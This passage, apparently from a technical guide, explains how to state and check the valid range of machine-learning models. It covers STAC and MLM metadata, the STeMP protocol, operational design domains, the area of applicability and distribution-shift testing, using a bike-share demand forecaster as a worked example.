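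The training data include two winters, but the test covers only four weeks of late summer, so the average error of 6.4 bikes was measured only in late summer. The map also colours districts without any stations, where the operator has neither training data nor test results. If the operator published the map, a planner could easily assume that the forecasts are reliable across the whole coloured area.

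The permitted range may be wider than the test range, but the developer should explain why. The operator allows dispatchers to use the forecasts until March, although f_260 has no test results from winter. To justify this, the operator could cite the average error of f_5 to f_35, the versions in use last January, if it was, say, 7.8 bikes, but should state that this is evidence about the series rather than f_260 itself.

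A statement of where and when a model is valid should also give the model's resolution. *STeMP* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a map of plant species richness that covers all of South America. The map's inputs have a resolution of 0.0833 degrees, or about 9.3 km at the equator, so each cell there covers about 86 square kilometres. A nature reserve of 20 square kilometres could fit inside one cell, and its wetland and forest would then get the same value. Redrawing the map with smaller cells would not help, because the inputs would be no more detailed. The bike forecaster has a similar limit in time, since a forecast of 37 bikes for the day can't show that the harbour will be empty by noon.

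### A range that software can search

Someone who needs a model for a particular region would like to search for it by place and date. The Open Geospatial Consortium's *SpatioTemporal Asset Catalog (STAC) Community Standard* (2025) defines a format that makes this possible for files about the Earth, such as satellite images. Each file has a record with a geometry, usually a polygon of longitudes and latitudes, and either one date or a start and an end date.

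The Machine Learning Model extension (MLM) adds fields to STAC that describe a model. *Machine Learning Model Specification for Cataloging Spatio-Temporal Models (Demo Paper)* (2024) introduced it to make geospatial models easier to find and reproduce. Its predecessor, *ML Model*, was also meant to help people discover models that "will work for a given geographic area". But the 2024 specification, *Machine Learning Model Extension*, requires only the model's name, architecture, tasks, inputs and outputs, and relies on STAC's general fields for places and times.

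The project's guide, *ML Model Extension Best Practices*, recommends setting a model's geometry and dates to the area and period its training data covers, where the model should also have learned enough to make predictions. Its example is a model trained on EuroSAT, a collection of European satellite images in ten land-cover classes. A developer could give the dates as 2015 to 2018 and the area as that of the European Urban Atlas, the land-use map used to label the images. The guide also accepts a wider range, because later years and other places may look similar. It leaves the range to the developer's judgement and allows users to apply the model outside it.

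This advice merges the training range with the permitted range. If two developers trained identical models on EuroSAT and followed the guide, one could publish "Europe, 2015 to 2018" and the other "the world, 2015 to 2030". However, the guide warns that very broad ranges rarely reflect what a model can do, and it recommends using the range of the training data or of a test that supports a wider claim.

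*Describe a trained machine learning model*, a 2025 tutorial, shows how ambiguous the result can be. It fills in an MLM record for a land-cover classifier with a rectangle in central California, about 160 by 210 km, and the dates 13 to 18 June 2023. It doesn't explain whether the rectangle and dates describe the classifier's training data, test data or predictions. The ten classes are the same as EuroSAT's. If the training images also came from EuroSAT, they were all taken on a different continent, about five years earlier. Many other values in the record are placeholders, so the rectangle and dates may have been chosen without much thought, but a search by place and date would treat them like those in any other record.

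The format can store all four ranges. The guide recommends that a model's record link to the records of its training, validation and test data, which can have their own polygons and dates, and that predictions have records that link back to the model. A developer could therefore reserve the model's own geometry and dates for the permitted range. This would work only if developers agreed on it, because software can't detect which convention a record follows.

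MLM is an awkward fit for the bike-share operator. Its developers designed it for models trained on satellite and aerial images, as Graser (2024) points out in *GeoAI*. The operator could still fill in a record, because the specification allows an empty list of image bands, but would have to explain inputs such as the weekday in free text.

### Where coordinates fail

A rectangle can contain regions without data. STAC partly solves this by allowing polygons of any shape, including several separate ones, and by requiring search services to use the polygon rather than its bounding rectangle. But a developer has to draw the polygon, and the code in the California tutorial just converts the rectangle into a four-cornered one.

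Even a carefully drawn polygon can include places the model doesn't cover. The EuroSAT images cover about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly a thousandth of Europe's area. Outlining every image would be accurate, but searches would rarely find the model because hardly any user's region would overlap with an image. An outline of Europe would make the model easier to find but would include Alpine glaciers. A classifier that has to choose one of the dataset's ten classes would get every glacier wrong, because none of the classes is ice. Searching by overlap can also return models that cover very little of the user's region, so a search for models of Europe would find one whose polygon covers only Malta.

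Conversely, a distant region may have the same environment. A vineyard in central Chile may look much like one in Spain from above, but "Europe, 2015 to 2018" excludes it. Dates make the comparison harder, because January in Chile resembles July in Spain. A developer could add Chile to the stated area, but should test the model there first, because the right labels may differ even if the images look alike, just as two cities with the same weather may differ in how many people cycle.

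Coordinates work well for recording where a developer has evidence, but they don't reliably predict where else a model will work. Predicting that requires comparing the inputs at a new location with those in the training data, as methods such as the area of applicability do.

### A protocol for environmental maps

Linnenbrink and colleagues published STeMP, the Spatio-Temporal Modelling Protocol, in July 2026. They observe that environmental researchers used to build a model for one particular map but increasingly publish models for others to apply. Studies often omit information those users need, such as where the training points lie, or scatter it between the main text and the appendix. The protocol has three parts:

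- **Overview** identifies the model, its authors and what it predicts.
- **Model** covers the training data, the inputs, the tests and the known limitations. It includes a map of the training locations, the area and period they come from, and the resolution of the inputs.
- **Prediction** covers the area, period and resolution of the resulting map, how the researchers tested it, and how uncertain it is. This part is optional, since a model need not come with a map.

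STeMP has separate fields for the training range and the prediction range, and for the resolution of the inputs and of the map. The uncertainty field can hold a range of likely values for each location, or an outline of the areas that the training data don't cover. STeMP has no field for where the developer permits use, and the closest is a free-text field for limitations.

A web application fills in many fields from the trained model and from maps of the training locations and the prediction area. It warns the researcher about four common problems:

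- a test that doesn't suit the task
- leakage of information from the test data into training
- no estimate of uncertainty although the training points are clustered, so that the model probably has to extrapolate
- inputs that merely stand in for location, such as coordinates, where these are inappropriate or the researcher hasn't selected the inputs carefully

A warning need not mean that the researcher has made a mistake, but it does call for a justification.

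The species map shows what this adds. Linnenbrink and colleagues first describe it as a typical paper might. A random forest predicts the number of plant species from elevation, climate and location, and reaches an R² of 0.7. The paper would then suggest that planning authorities can use the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues list five questions that a user might ask, and answer them from the completed protocol:

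| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How are the training points distributed in the prediction area? | In clusters |
| Can one trust the R² of 0.7, and for which area? | It is probably too high for South America as a whole, because the test covered only places close to training points |
| What causes the patterns on the map? | Probably the use of location as an input, which can produce artificial patterns when the training points are clustered |
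| Can one use the model for North America? | Not without further tests |
| Can one use the map for local planning? | It is better suited to questions about the whole continent |

The application detected the clusters by comparing the distances between training points with the distances from the prediction area to the nearest training point. The researchers had tested the model by hiding training points at random. In a cluster, a hidden point usually has close neighbours that remain in the training data, so the test is easier than predicting for a remote part of the Amazon. The R² is correct for the test range, but papers typically present it as if it applied to the whole prediction range.

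The protocol can show that nobody has tested the model in North America, but documentation alone cannot show how well the model would perform there. Linnenbrink and colleagues also chose the example themselves, and its flaws are the kind their software checks for. They have not yet shown that the protocol helps users who don't know in advance what is wrong.

STeMP is also less useful for a model series. Its fields cover the period of the data and how the data's dates match those of the inputs, but Linnenbrink and colleagues acknowledge that it still deals mainly with space. It has no field for the model's version or an expiry date, so the bike-share operator would have to add both.

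### Conditions of operation

Some models are valid under particular conditions rather than in particular places. A model that monitors a factory pump should work equally well on an identical pump in another country but may fail on a different pump in the next room. For such models, engineers use an operational design domain, which describes the conditions under which they expect a system to perform well.

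*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a documentation template for industrial models that includes the domain in which a model is valid. The description of this domain should cover the characteristics of the equipment and site, the modes of operation and the relevant environmental ranges. A developer can set an acceptable range for each sensor by hand, or find the limits of the training data with a kernel density estimate, which is a smooth estimate of how common different values are in those data.

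The developer can use the domain to monitor whether new data drift out of it, and to find parts that the training data don't cover and design tests for them. The second use requires a domain set independently of the training data, because a domain defined as wherever there are training data has no gaps to find. The operator should start from the conditions in which it expects to send vans, perhaps −10 to 38 degrees. If the training data run only from −6 to 35 degrees, the operator knows it must test the forecaster on colder and hotter days, or exclude them from the domain.

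Separate ranges for each input, like a rectangle on a map, can include areas with no training data. For example, the training data may include days of 35 degrees and days with 40 mm of rain, but no day with both. A density estimate over both inputs together would reveal this gap, but such estimates need more data as the number of inputs grows.

Windmann and colleagues filled in their card for a model that estimates the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank from other measurements, which can avoid slow and costly laboratory tests. The card gives the model's intended use as research on simulated fermentations and rules out using it in production or to control equipment automatically. The listed limitations include synthetic data and tests that omit long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults and disturbances in the supply of raw material. Because the model is intended for simulated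 fermentations, using it on a real factory tank would be outside its intended use even if every sensor reading were within the permitted range.

For the same reason, the bike-share operator has to include conditions in the operational design domain that are not inputs to its model, such as "no new metro stop near the station." An employee has to check this condition, because the inputs look the same before and after the metro stop opens.

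Retraining can also hide gradual change. If software recalculates the domain every night from the newest training data, the domain will drift along with the data, and the change may never trigger an alarm. The operator should therefore keep the domain fixed until someone reviews it.

### Why training dates cannot serve as validity dates

Every forecast that f_260 makes is for a date after its training data end. If the operator gave the training dates as the range of validity, that would rule out every use of the forecaster. The same problem need not arise for places, because a new place can lie inside the area that the training data cover.

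Leaving the end date open, by contrast, makes the stated period too long. According to MLM's guide, a model that works for any period would ideally have no end date, but STAC doesn't allow this for a date range. The guide suggests using 31 December 9999 as the end date or giving only the publication date. With the 9999 end date, a search for models valid in the year 5000 would find the model.

A useful claim about the future needs a way to end. There are three main options:

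- **An expiry date** ends the claim even if everyone has forgotten about it. It suits models whose true outcomes arrive late or never, such as a land-cover map that nobody will check on the ground. But the date may be too early for a stable model and too late after a sudden change.
- **A review date** commits the developer to looking at the evidence and deciding whether to extend the claim. As in the operator's statement of use, the claim should lapse if nobody carries out the review.
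- **A monitored condition**, such as an average error above 9 bikes, ends the claim when the model actually gets worse. It needs outcomes or other current data, and some bad forecasts will already have done harm before it takes effect.

The operator can base an expiry date on how fast an old version gets worse. For example, it could keep running f_100, the version from 6 April, in the background without updating it. If the version's average error starts at 6 bikes and rises by a quarter of a bike each week, it reaches the limit of 9 after 12 weeks. An expiry date four weeks after a version's release would then leave a good margin. The operator still needs the monitored condition, because this evidence comes from one version in one season and a new metro line could push the error past the limit in a day.

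Dates alone also leave out the season and how far ahead the model forecasts. Graser tested several methods of forecasting the number of bikes available at stations in Vienna. The data covered 120 stations from May to December 2019, but Graser used them only up to mid-August, before a gap in the records and the quieter autumn and winter. Giving the test range as "Vienna, 2019" would therefore be misleading. TimeGPT, a general-purpose forecasting model, had a typical error (root mean square) of 2.3 bikes one hour ahead, 4.8 twelve hours ahead and 5.7 a day ahead. Forecasting the past average gave an error of about 7.0 at all three horizons, so TimeGPT's advantage shrank from 4.7 bikes at one hour to 1.4 at a day. A user who saw only the one-hour error would expect day-ahead forecasts to be much more accurate than they are.

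### How the dates move with retraining

The operator now trains on a sliding window, which means that it drops the oldest day whenever it adds a new one. Thirty days after f_260, the dates should look like this:

| | f_260 | f_290 |
|---|---|---|
| In use from | 13 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Training data | 16 August 2024 to 15 August 2026 | 15 September 2024 to 14 September 2026 |
| Test data | 16 August to 12 September 2026 | 15 September to 12 October 2026 |
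| Version expires if nothing replaces it | 11 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Statement lapses without a review | 13 March 2027 | 13 March 2027 |

Software can update the training, test and version expiry dates every night. The version's expiry date matters only if retraining stops. If the retraining program crashes and nobody notices, dispatchers stop relying on the last version after four weeks.

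The review date must not change when the model is retrained. If it were always six months after the latest retraining, each night's retraining would postpone it by a day and the review would never happen. The review is still needed because retraining on newer data doesn't show whether dispatchers still use the forecasts as intended or whether the stated conditions still hold.

The start of a sliding window matters as much as its end, because the training range loses old conditions as it gains new ones. If the window were 90 days instead of two years, the version in use on 1 December would have training data from 5 August to 2 November. That data would include no winter, whereas the data for f_0 included two. A statement allowing year-round use could therefore be right for f_0 but wrong for its successor. An operator that shortens the window should also review the permitted range.

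In STAC, each version of a model could have its own record, and MLM's guide recommends using the Version Extension to link the records of retrained models. But when several versions exist, users still have to work out which one they need. AIOPEN's *Using the STAC Specification*, the instructions for an online marketplace of Earth-observation models, for example, makes version numbers optional and explains that users can't filter by them. For a model with a new version every night, a single record for the series that points to the current version would be easier to use.

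### A range statement for the bike-share forecaster

The operator could add the following to its statement of 13 September:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Places** | Stations of the scheme that opened at least two months ago. Street corners without a station and other cities are excluded. |
| **Resolution** | One station and one whole day. The forecasts don't show when during the day a station will run out. |
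| **Horizon** | The next day only |
| **Training range** | 16 August 2024 to 15 August 2026. Software updates this row every night. |
| **Test range** | 16 August to 12 September 2026, with an average error of 6.4 bikes. Software updates this row every night. |
| **Evidence for winter** | None for f_260. Versions f_5 to f_35 had an average error of 7.8 bikes in January 2026. |
| **Conditions** | A forecast temperature of −6 to 35 degrees and no more than 40 mm of rain; the fares of September 2026; no metro stop opened near the station since this statement |
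| **End of validity** | For f_260: 11 October 2026. For the series: 13 March 2027 without a review, or earlier if the error exceeds the limits in the statement of use. |
| **Outside the range** | Dispatchers use the fixed van timetable. |

Software can check the weather and the dates every morning. If the weather service predicts 37 degrees for Saturday, dispatchers use the timetable that day and return to the model's forecasts on Sunday. A person has to track changes to the fares and the metro, so the operator should name an employee who will hear of them in advance. Nobody has to rewrite the statement for new stations, because under its rule a station that opened on 1 August enters the range on 1 October.

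## Checking whether new inputs resemble the training data

Separate limits on temperature and rainfall, like those in the range statement for f_260, can allow combinations that are missing from the training data. For example, a forecast of 33 degrees and 30 mm of rain is within both limits, even if no day in the training data was both that hot and that wet. A distance-based check measures how far the forecast day is from the most similar day in the training data.

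Checking whether new inputs resemble the training data helps show where a model's predictions can be trusted. Machine-learning models can fit complicated relationships, but their predictions may be badly wrong for inputs unlike those they were trained on. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) gives the example of a global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms. The map shows predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although there were no training data from either region.

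Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing predictions only within a model's area of applicability. This is the part of the map where the inputs are similar enough to the training data that the cross-validated error should hold. In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into parts called folds, then tests the model on each fold after training it on the others.

### Calculating the dissimilarity index

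To draw the area, one first calculates a dissimilarity index for each new input:

1. **Scale the inputs.** From each value, subtract that input's mean in the training data and divide by its standard deviation, so that degrees and millimetres become comparable.
2. **Weight them.** Multiply each scaled input j by its importance to the model, w_j.
3. **Find the nearest training point.** The distance between points a and b, with scaled values z, is d(a, b) = √(Σ w_j² (z_aj − z_bj)²). Take the smallest distance from the new point to any training point.
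4. **Divide by the mean distance** between all pairs of training points.

The index is 0 if the new point is identical to a training point. It is above 1 if the distance from the new point to its nearest training point is greater than the average distance between training points. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles both distances.

Suppose the most similar training day to the hot, wet one had 28.2 degrees and 22 mm of rain, and was the same in every other input. If the standard deviations are 8 degrees and 5 mm, the two days differ by 0.6 in scaled temperature and 1.6 in scaled rainfall. With weights of 1 for temperature and 0.25 for rainfall, and a mean training distance of 1.5, the index is

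√((1 × 0.6)² + (0.25 × 1.6)²) / 1.5 = 0.72 / 1.5 = 0.48

### Setting the threshold

Whether 0.48 is too high depends on how dissimilar the test cases were in cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma therefore calculate an index for every training point, using its distance to the nearest training point in a different fold. They ignore points in the same fold because the model tested on that point wasn't trained on them.

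The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers. An outlier is any value above the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the 25th percentile is 0.15 and the 75th is 0.29, the limit is

0.29 + 1.5 × (0.29 − 0.15) = 0.50

The hot, wet day is then just inside the area of applicability.

The exact rule has changed. In the preprint of the same title, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile of the training values, which gave a threshold of 0.59 in their case study. The published rule gave 0.64.

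The group's software, an R package called CAST, has also changed. In a build from June 2024, the file *R/trainDI.R* sets the threshold at the limit itself, here 0.50, or at the largest training value if that is lower. According to a comment in the code, earlier versions used the largest training value that was not an outlier. If that value were 0.47, the hot, wet day would be outside under the old rule and inside under the new one. The manual for CAST 1.1.1, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as the "(outlier-removed) maximum", which could mean either rule. Anyone who publishes such an area should therefore state the threshold and the software version.

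The choice of folds usually matters more. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training points in tight clusters around 50 locations. Assigning points to folds at random gave a cross-validated error of 0.019 and a threshold so low that most of the map fell outside the area. Holding out whole clusters raised the error to 0.036 and made the area much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each cross-validated error was somewhat too low but roughly right for its own area.

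The bike-share data have the same problem, because all 200 stations share a day's weather. With random folds, most rows would closely resemble a row in another fold, from a neighbouring station on the same day. The threshold would be close to zero, so almost any new day would count as unfamiliar. The operator should hold out whole days, or preferably whole weeks.

### Why the area belongs to one model version

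Now suppose that f_290 relies mainly on rainfall, so that the weights of temperature and rainfall are swapped. If the nearest training day, the mean distance and the threshold stay the same for simplicity, the index of the hot, wet day becomes

√((0.25 × 0.6)² + (1 × 1.6)²) / 1.5 = 1.61 / 1.5 = 1.07

This is more than twice the threshold, although the weather is the same. In practice, the other three quantities would change too, and a different training day might become the nearest.

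An area of applicability is specific to one model version, like the error figures in the range statement. New training data can change the area even if the weights stay the same, for example when a shorter training window leaves out winter data.

CAST stores the training data, weights, scaling values, mean distance and threshold together, so the operator could save this record with each version. Two years of rides make 146,000 rows, or about 10.7 billion pairs to compare every night, so the operator would probably estimate the mean distance from a random sample of rows.

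### How well the area predicts errors

Checking whether the cross-validated error holds inside the area requires knowing the true outcome everywhere on the map. Meyer and Pebesma therefore simulated outcomes for all of Europe from six climate variables. They combined 81 such outcomes with four sample sizes, from 25 to 100 training points, and drew three random samples for each combination. For each of the resulting 972 prediction tasks, they trained a random forest on 19 climate variables.

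On average, the true error matched the cross-validated error inside the area but was considerably larger outside it. In the task described in most detail, the outcome ranged from 0 to 1 and the cross-validated error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.44 outside it and 0.10 over the whole map, which implies that only about 3% of the map lay outside. A test on randomly chosen places could easily have missed such a small region.

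Meyer and Pebesma also compared the index with a common measure of uncertainty, the disagreement between the trees in the forest. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true errors, while the disagreement followed a very different pattern from them. All the trees learn from samples of the same data, so their predictions can be similar even where there is no training data.

These simulations suit the method because the outcome is an exact function of the climate variables. Most errors therefore come from gaps in the training data, which the index measures. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the link will be weaker when the inputs predict the outcome poorly. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), restricting a map to its area of applicability also brought its true accuracy closer to the cross-validated figure.

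### Counting the training points nearby

The index uses only the nearest training point, so a single odd day in the training data, perhaps caused by a faulty rain gauge, can bring similar days inside the area. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, propose counting all the training points within the threshold distance, which they call the local data point density. This count is 0 outside the area and at least 1 inside.

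They tested it on an invented outcome for Europe, with 100 training points that were either spread at random or grouped in ten clusters of ten:

| | Random points | Clustered points |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated error | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True error, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| True error inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Average count on the map | 18 | 31 |
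| R² when predicting local error from the index | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| R² when predicting local error from the count | 0.74 | 0.71 |

With random points, the true error for the whole map was twice the cross-validated error. Most of the difference comes from the tenth of the map outside the area, where the error works out to about 0.3. Inside the area, the error was above the cross-validated figure where the count was low and well below it where the count was high. The count predicted local errors better than the index did, although with clustered points it greatly overestimated them in some places. This evidence comes from only two samples and one invented outcome.

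Schumacher and colleagues also applied the count to a map of plant species in South America, based on 703 survey plots. The western Amazon looked safe because it had a low index. But few plots resembled it, whereas the average location on the map had 50 similar plots.

The bike-share operator would have to adapt the count. One earlier storm could contribute as many as 200 similar rows, one for each station, and make a stormy day look common in the training data. Counting similar days instead of rows would avoid this.

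Schumacher and colleagues caution that a high count of training points doesn't guarantee a good prediction, and that a single point can be enough where the outcome hardly varies. They don't yet use the count to define the area, but suggest that it might one day replace the index for that purpose.

### Checking each input's range

An older check comes from ecology. Elith, Kearney and Phillips introduced the multivariate environmental similarity surface in *The art of modelling range-shifting species* (2010), to show where a model of a species' habitat faces unfamiliar conditions. It gives each input a score that depends on f, the percentage of training points with a lower value:

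| New value | Score |
|---|---|
| Below the training minimum | 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) |
| In the lower half of the training values | 2f |
| In the upper half of the training values | 2 × (100 − f) |
| Above the training maximum | 100 × (maximum − value) / (maximum − minimum) |

Each input's score is 100 at the training median and negative outside the training range. For example, a day of 39.1 degrees is above the training maximum by 4.1 degrees, or 10% of the 41-degree training range, so its score is −10. A location's final score is the lowest of its inputs' scores.

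The result is easy to explain because the input with the lowest score determines it. The check also doesn't use importance scores, so it gives the same result for every model with the same training data. However, it examines each input separately. If 99% of training days were cooler than the hot, wet day and 98% were drier, its scores are 2 and 4. The final score of 2 is positive, so the day counts as within range even if no training day was both hot and wet. Meyer and Pebesma make this criticism of range-based methods and add that such methods miss gaps in the middle of a range.

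Researchers can combine several checks. *Variation in wood density across South American tropical forests* flags places where an input falls outside its training range and places where predictions are sensitive to which half of the data the model was trained on. *Drivers and trends of global soil microbial carbon over two decades* combines the area of applicability with a limit on the Mahalanobis distance from the average training point, a distance that accounts for correlations between inputs.

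### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use models to predict a molecule's activity, such as whether it is toxic, from its structure. A model's applicability domain is the set of molecules for which it is reliable. Meyer and Pebesma applied this idea to maps and cite several ways of defining the domain, including the outer boundary of the training data, the distance to several nearest neighbours and the local density of training molecules. The main difference in use is that chemists usually want to know about one molecule at a time, while mapmakers want to outline a whole region.

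Another approach sets the limit by the size of the errors. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) groups held-out cases by their dissimilarity to the training data and measures the error in each group. In one example with a random forest, the three groups with a dissimilarity above 0.85 had unacceptably large errors and all the others had acceptable ones, so 0.85 became the limit. In 16 of 20 tests, some limit separated the acceptable groups from the unacceptable ones perfectly. The bike-share operator could find the dissimilarity at which the average error passes 9 bikes this way. However, the approach needs enough unusual cases with known outcomes, and a group with an acceptable average error can still contain some very bad predictions.

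A developer can compare whole data sets by training a classifier to distinguish training data from new data, much like the classifier described earlier that explains drift. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) uses this method to measure how different a prediction area is from the training data. This could help the operator compare a second city with its own, but dispatchers could not use one overall figure to decide whether to trust tomorrow's forecast for a particular station.

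### Objections about inputs and weights

All these checks depend on which inputs the developer chose. If the forecaster uses a station's coordinates, every station in a distant second city will be outside the area, but if it uses the distance to the city centre, many may be inside. Neither result shows whether people in that city cycle as much. The index also can't detect a change that isn't in the inputs, such as the new metro line. Meyer and Pebesma regard being inside the area as a precondition for a reliable prediction, but "in no way" as a guarantee.

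A model can also predict poorly inside its area of applicability. In the CAST tutorial *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, Meyer (2022) draws the area for a soil moisture model with a cross-validated R² of about 0.01. Predictions inside that area are about as accurate as in cross-validation, so they are nearly useless.

Importance scores are less reliable than the inputs themselves, because the resulting area depends on how the scores are calculated. Meyer and Pebesma used permutation importance. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026), which checks how far a forest model applies across the Carpathian Mountains, uses a score that measures how much each input improves the splits in the model's decision trees. Scores based on small samples can also be misleading. In another example in Meyer's tutorial, a random forest trained on 20 points gave one of six inputs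 a weight of 0, although all six were used to simulate the outcome. That input then has no effect on the index, however unusual its value.

Permutation importance may also put the weights on the wrong scale. In the model y = 2x1 + x2, where both inputs have a variance of 1, a change of one standard deviation in x1 moves the prediction twice as much as the same change in x2. But under squared error, the permutation importance of x1 is 8 and that of x2 is 2, so the index gives x1 four times the weight of x2.

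Meyer and Pebesma reply that disagreement about importance is a general problem in machine learning, and they recommend using the most accurate importance score available for the type of model. They concede that the weighting has no formal statistical justification, but they report that it raised the correlation between the index and the true error from 0.62 to 0.71 in their detailed example. The improvement is modest, so an operator with unstable importance scores could reasonably calculate the index with and without weights, and distrust forecasts that fail either test.

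CAST can't scale an input that never varies in the training data, so it stops with an error. The price in Victoria in the earlier electricity data was such an input, because it was zero at first. A developer who removed that input to make the program run wouldn't notice when real prices appeared. A simple range check would catch the change, because any price above zero is outside the training range.

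### Objections about distance and the threshold

Distances become less informative as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a model has 100 independent, normally distributed inputs of equal weight. Two random training points are typically about 14.1 apart, and nearly all pairs are between 12 and 16 apart. A new point that is ordinary in 99 inputs but five standard deviations from the mean in one is typically about 15.0 from a training point, only 6% farther.

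According to Meyer and Pebesma, weighting reduces this problem because a few important inputs then dominate the distance. Removing inputs also helps. In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) reduced the inputs of a plant species model from 11 to 5 before calculating its area, and the cross-validated error fell slightly, from 33.3 to 32.0 species. But neither solution helps much if a model relies on 100 inputs.

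The index also depends on the scale of each input. Replacing rainfall in millimetres with its logarithm changes the index a great deal but barely changes a random forest's predictions, because the forest's splits depend only on the order of the values. In millimetres, 20 and 40 are twenty times as far apart as 1 and 2, but on a logarithmic scale both pairs are equally far apart. Meyer and Pebesma list this dependence on scale among the method's unresolved problems.

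Another objection is that risk grows gradually, while the threshold is sharp. Dispatchers would use the forecast on a day with an index of 0.49 and the timetable on a day with 0.51, although the two days are almost equally risky. Meyer and Pebesma respond by estimating the error for each value of the index. They sort the cross-validated predictions by index, calculate the error in a moving window of ten predictions, and fit a curve that can only rise. To cover inputs that are more unusual, they repeat the cross-validation with different folds, some of which hold out large groups of similar points. In their example with clustered points, this extended the usable range of the index from 0.50 to 0.79. A user can then choose the largest error they are willing to accept.

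These estimates are rough, with an average R² of only 0.21 with the true errors inside the area across the 972 simulations. The index thus seems better at identifying places where a model has no support than at ranking the places where it has some. A sharp limit helps the operator because dispatchers can follow it without interpreting a curve. The operator can still show them how close a day is to the limit by using CAST to rescale the index so that the threshold is 1, as Meyer and colleagues explain in the manual. The hot, wet day would then have an index of 0.96 under f_260.

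Finally, some models extrapolate well. Suppose the training data include only days of up to 25 degrees, and the number of riders at a station rises by one with each degree. On a day of 27 degrees, a linear model correctly forecasts two more riders than at 25. A random forest, which averages past outcomes, forecasts about the same number as at 25. If temperature is the only input, both models have the same index, so the check would treat them alike at the same threshold, even though only the linear model is right.

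Meyer and Pebesma agree that a high index doesn't necessarily mean a large error, but they argue that nobody can tell from the training data whether the error will be large. If ridership rises by one bike per degree up to 28 degrees and then falls at the same rate, there are two fewer riders at 33 degrees than at 25. The linear model forecasts eight more and is wrong by 10 bikes, while the forest is wrong by only 2. An operator could justify using the linear model outside its area with independent evidence that the trend continues, such as results from a hotter city, but not with good performance on days below 25 degrees.

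## Testing a model in a place or period it was not built on

Suppose the bike-share operator uses its forecaster in a second city, where every day falls inside the area of applicability of f_260. The forecasts could still be far too high, because people there may cycle much less. No comparison of inputs can reveal this difference.

### Why inputs alone are not enough

Suppose the second city could be either A or B, which have the same weather, calendar and stations, so that P_A(X) = P_B(X). On a dry Tuesday, riders at the central station take 45 bikes in A and 25 in B. The forecaster predicts 45 in both, which is correct in A but 20 too many in B. The operator cannot find out which city they are in with a check that uses no outcomes, because the inputs have the same distribution in both.

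1. Such a check has only the model, its training data and the new inputs to work with.
2. The model and the training data are the same in both cases, and the new inputs have the same distribution.
3. The check therefore gives each possible result with the same probability in A as in B.
4. If it raises an alarm with probability α in B, where it should, it also raises one with probability α in A, where it shouldn't.

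The check is right with probability 1 − α in A and α in B. These probabilities add up to 1, so the check can't be right more than half the time in both cities, and tossing a coin would do as well. Collecting more inputs doesn't help. Estimates of the error have the same problem: an estimate of 10 bikes for dry Tuesdays is off by 10 in either city, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

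Even if real changes usually leave some trace in the inputs, the model may not have learned what that trace means for ridership. The operator could add the distance to the nearest metro stop, for example, and A and B might then look different. But if the training data come from a city without a metro, the model can't have learned how that distance affects ridership. The operator would know that something was new, but not whether it changed ridership.

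Methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes therefore have to assume something about how the new place or period differs from the old one:

| Method | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| Measure the distance to the training data | Similar inputs still lead to similar outcomes |
| Reweight known errors | Only P(X) has changed, and the test data include every kind of new input |
| Correct for outcome frequency | Only P(Y) has changed, while P(X\|Y) is the same |
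| Average the model's confidence | The model's stated probabilities are as accurate as before |
| Compare several models | Models that agree are right as often as before |

Reweighting a model's known errors gives an estimate of its error in a new place. Suppose the forecaster's average error at home is 5 bikes on dry days and 9 on wet days. With 20% wet days, its overall error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8 bikes. If half the days in the second city are wet, the estimate there is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7 bikes. This estimate is correct under pure covariate shift, but it would be much too low in city B.

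The correction for outcome frequency suits the earlier example of a disease that gives 80% of patients a cough, while 10% of people without it cough too. If 17% of new patients cough, the share p who have the disease follows from

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17

so p is 10%, and nobody had to diagnose a single new patient. But if a cold is going round as well, more healthy people cough and the estimate is too high.

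The easiest way to estimate a classifier's accuracy is from its confidence. If its predictions have an average probability of 90%, and such probabilities were accurate in past tests, one would expect it to be right 90% of the time. But if P(Y|X) changes, the classifier still gives the same inputs the same probabilities, even if it is now right only 60% of the time. Comparing several models has the same weakness, because models trained on the same old data can all be wrong in the same way.

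### Holding out data that resemble the intended use

To test the model properly, the operator needs outcomes, and before release these have to come from data it already has. Which data it should hold out depends on where it wants to use the model:

| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Tomorrow, at existing stations | The latest days, for all stations |
| A new station, in a period the training data cover | Whole stations |
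| A new station next month | Whole stations and the latest days together |
| A second city | Whole cities |

The CAST package can create the first three kinds of split, which Meyer and colleagues call leave-time-out, leave-location-out and leave-location-and-time-out. The split in the table's last row requires data from several cities, so an operator with one city cannot use it to test how well the forecaster transfers. An operator with five cities gets only five results from this test, even if each city supplies a hundred thousand rows of data.

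A new place is often a harder test than a new period. Gauch and Lin (2020), in *A Data Scientist's Guide to Streamflow Prediction*, explain why for models that predict a river's flow from the weather. Within one river basin, the relation between rain and flow stays fairly constant over the years, although climate change may alter it. In another basin, the relation may be completely different because the soil and slopes differ. Gauch and Lin also warn that river datasets for different countries rely on different weather products with different biases. A model trained on the US dataset can therefore fail in Chile partly because the Chilean dataset records different values for the same weather.

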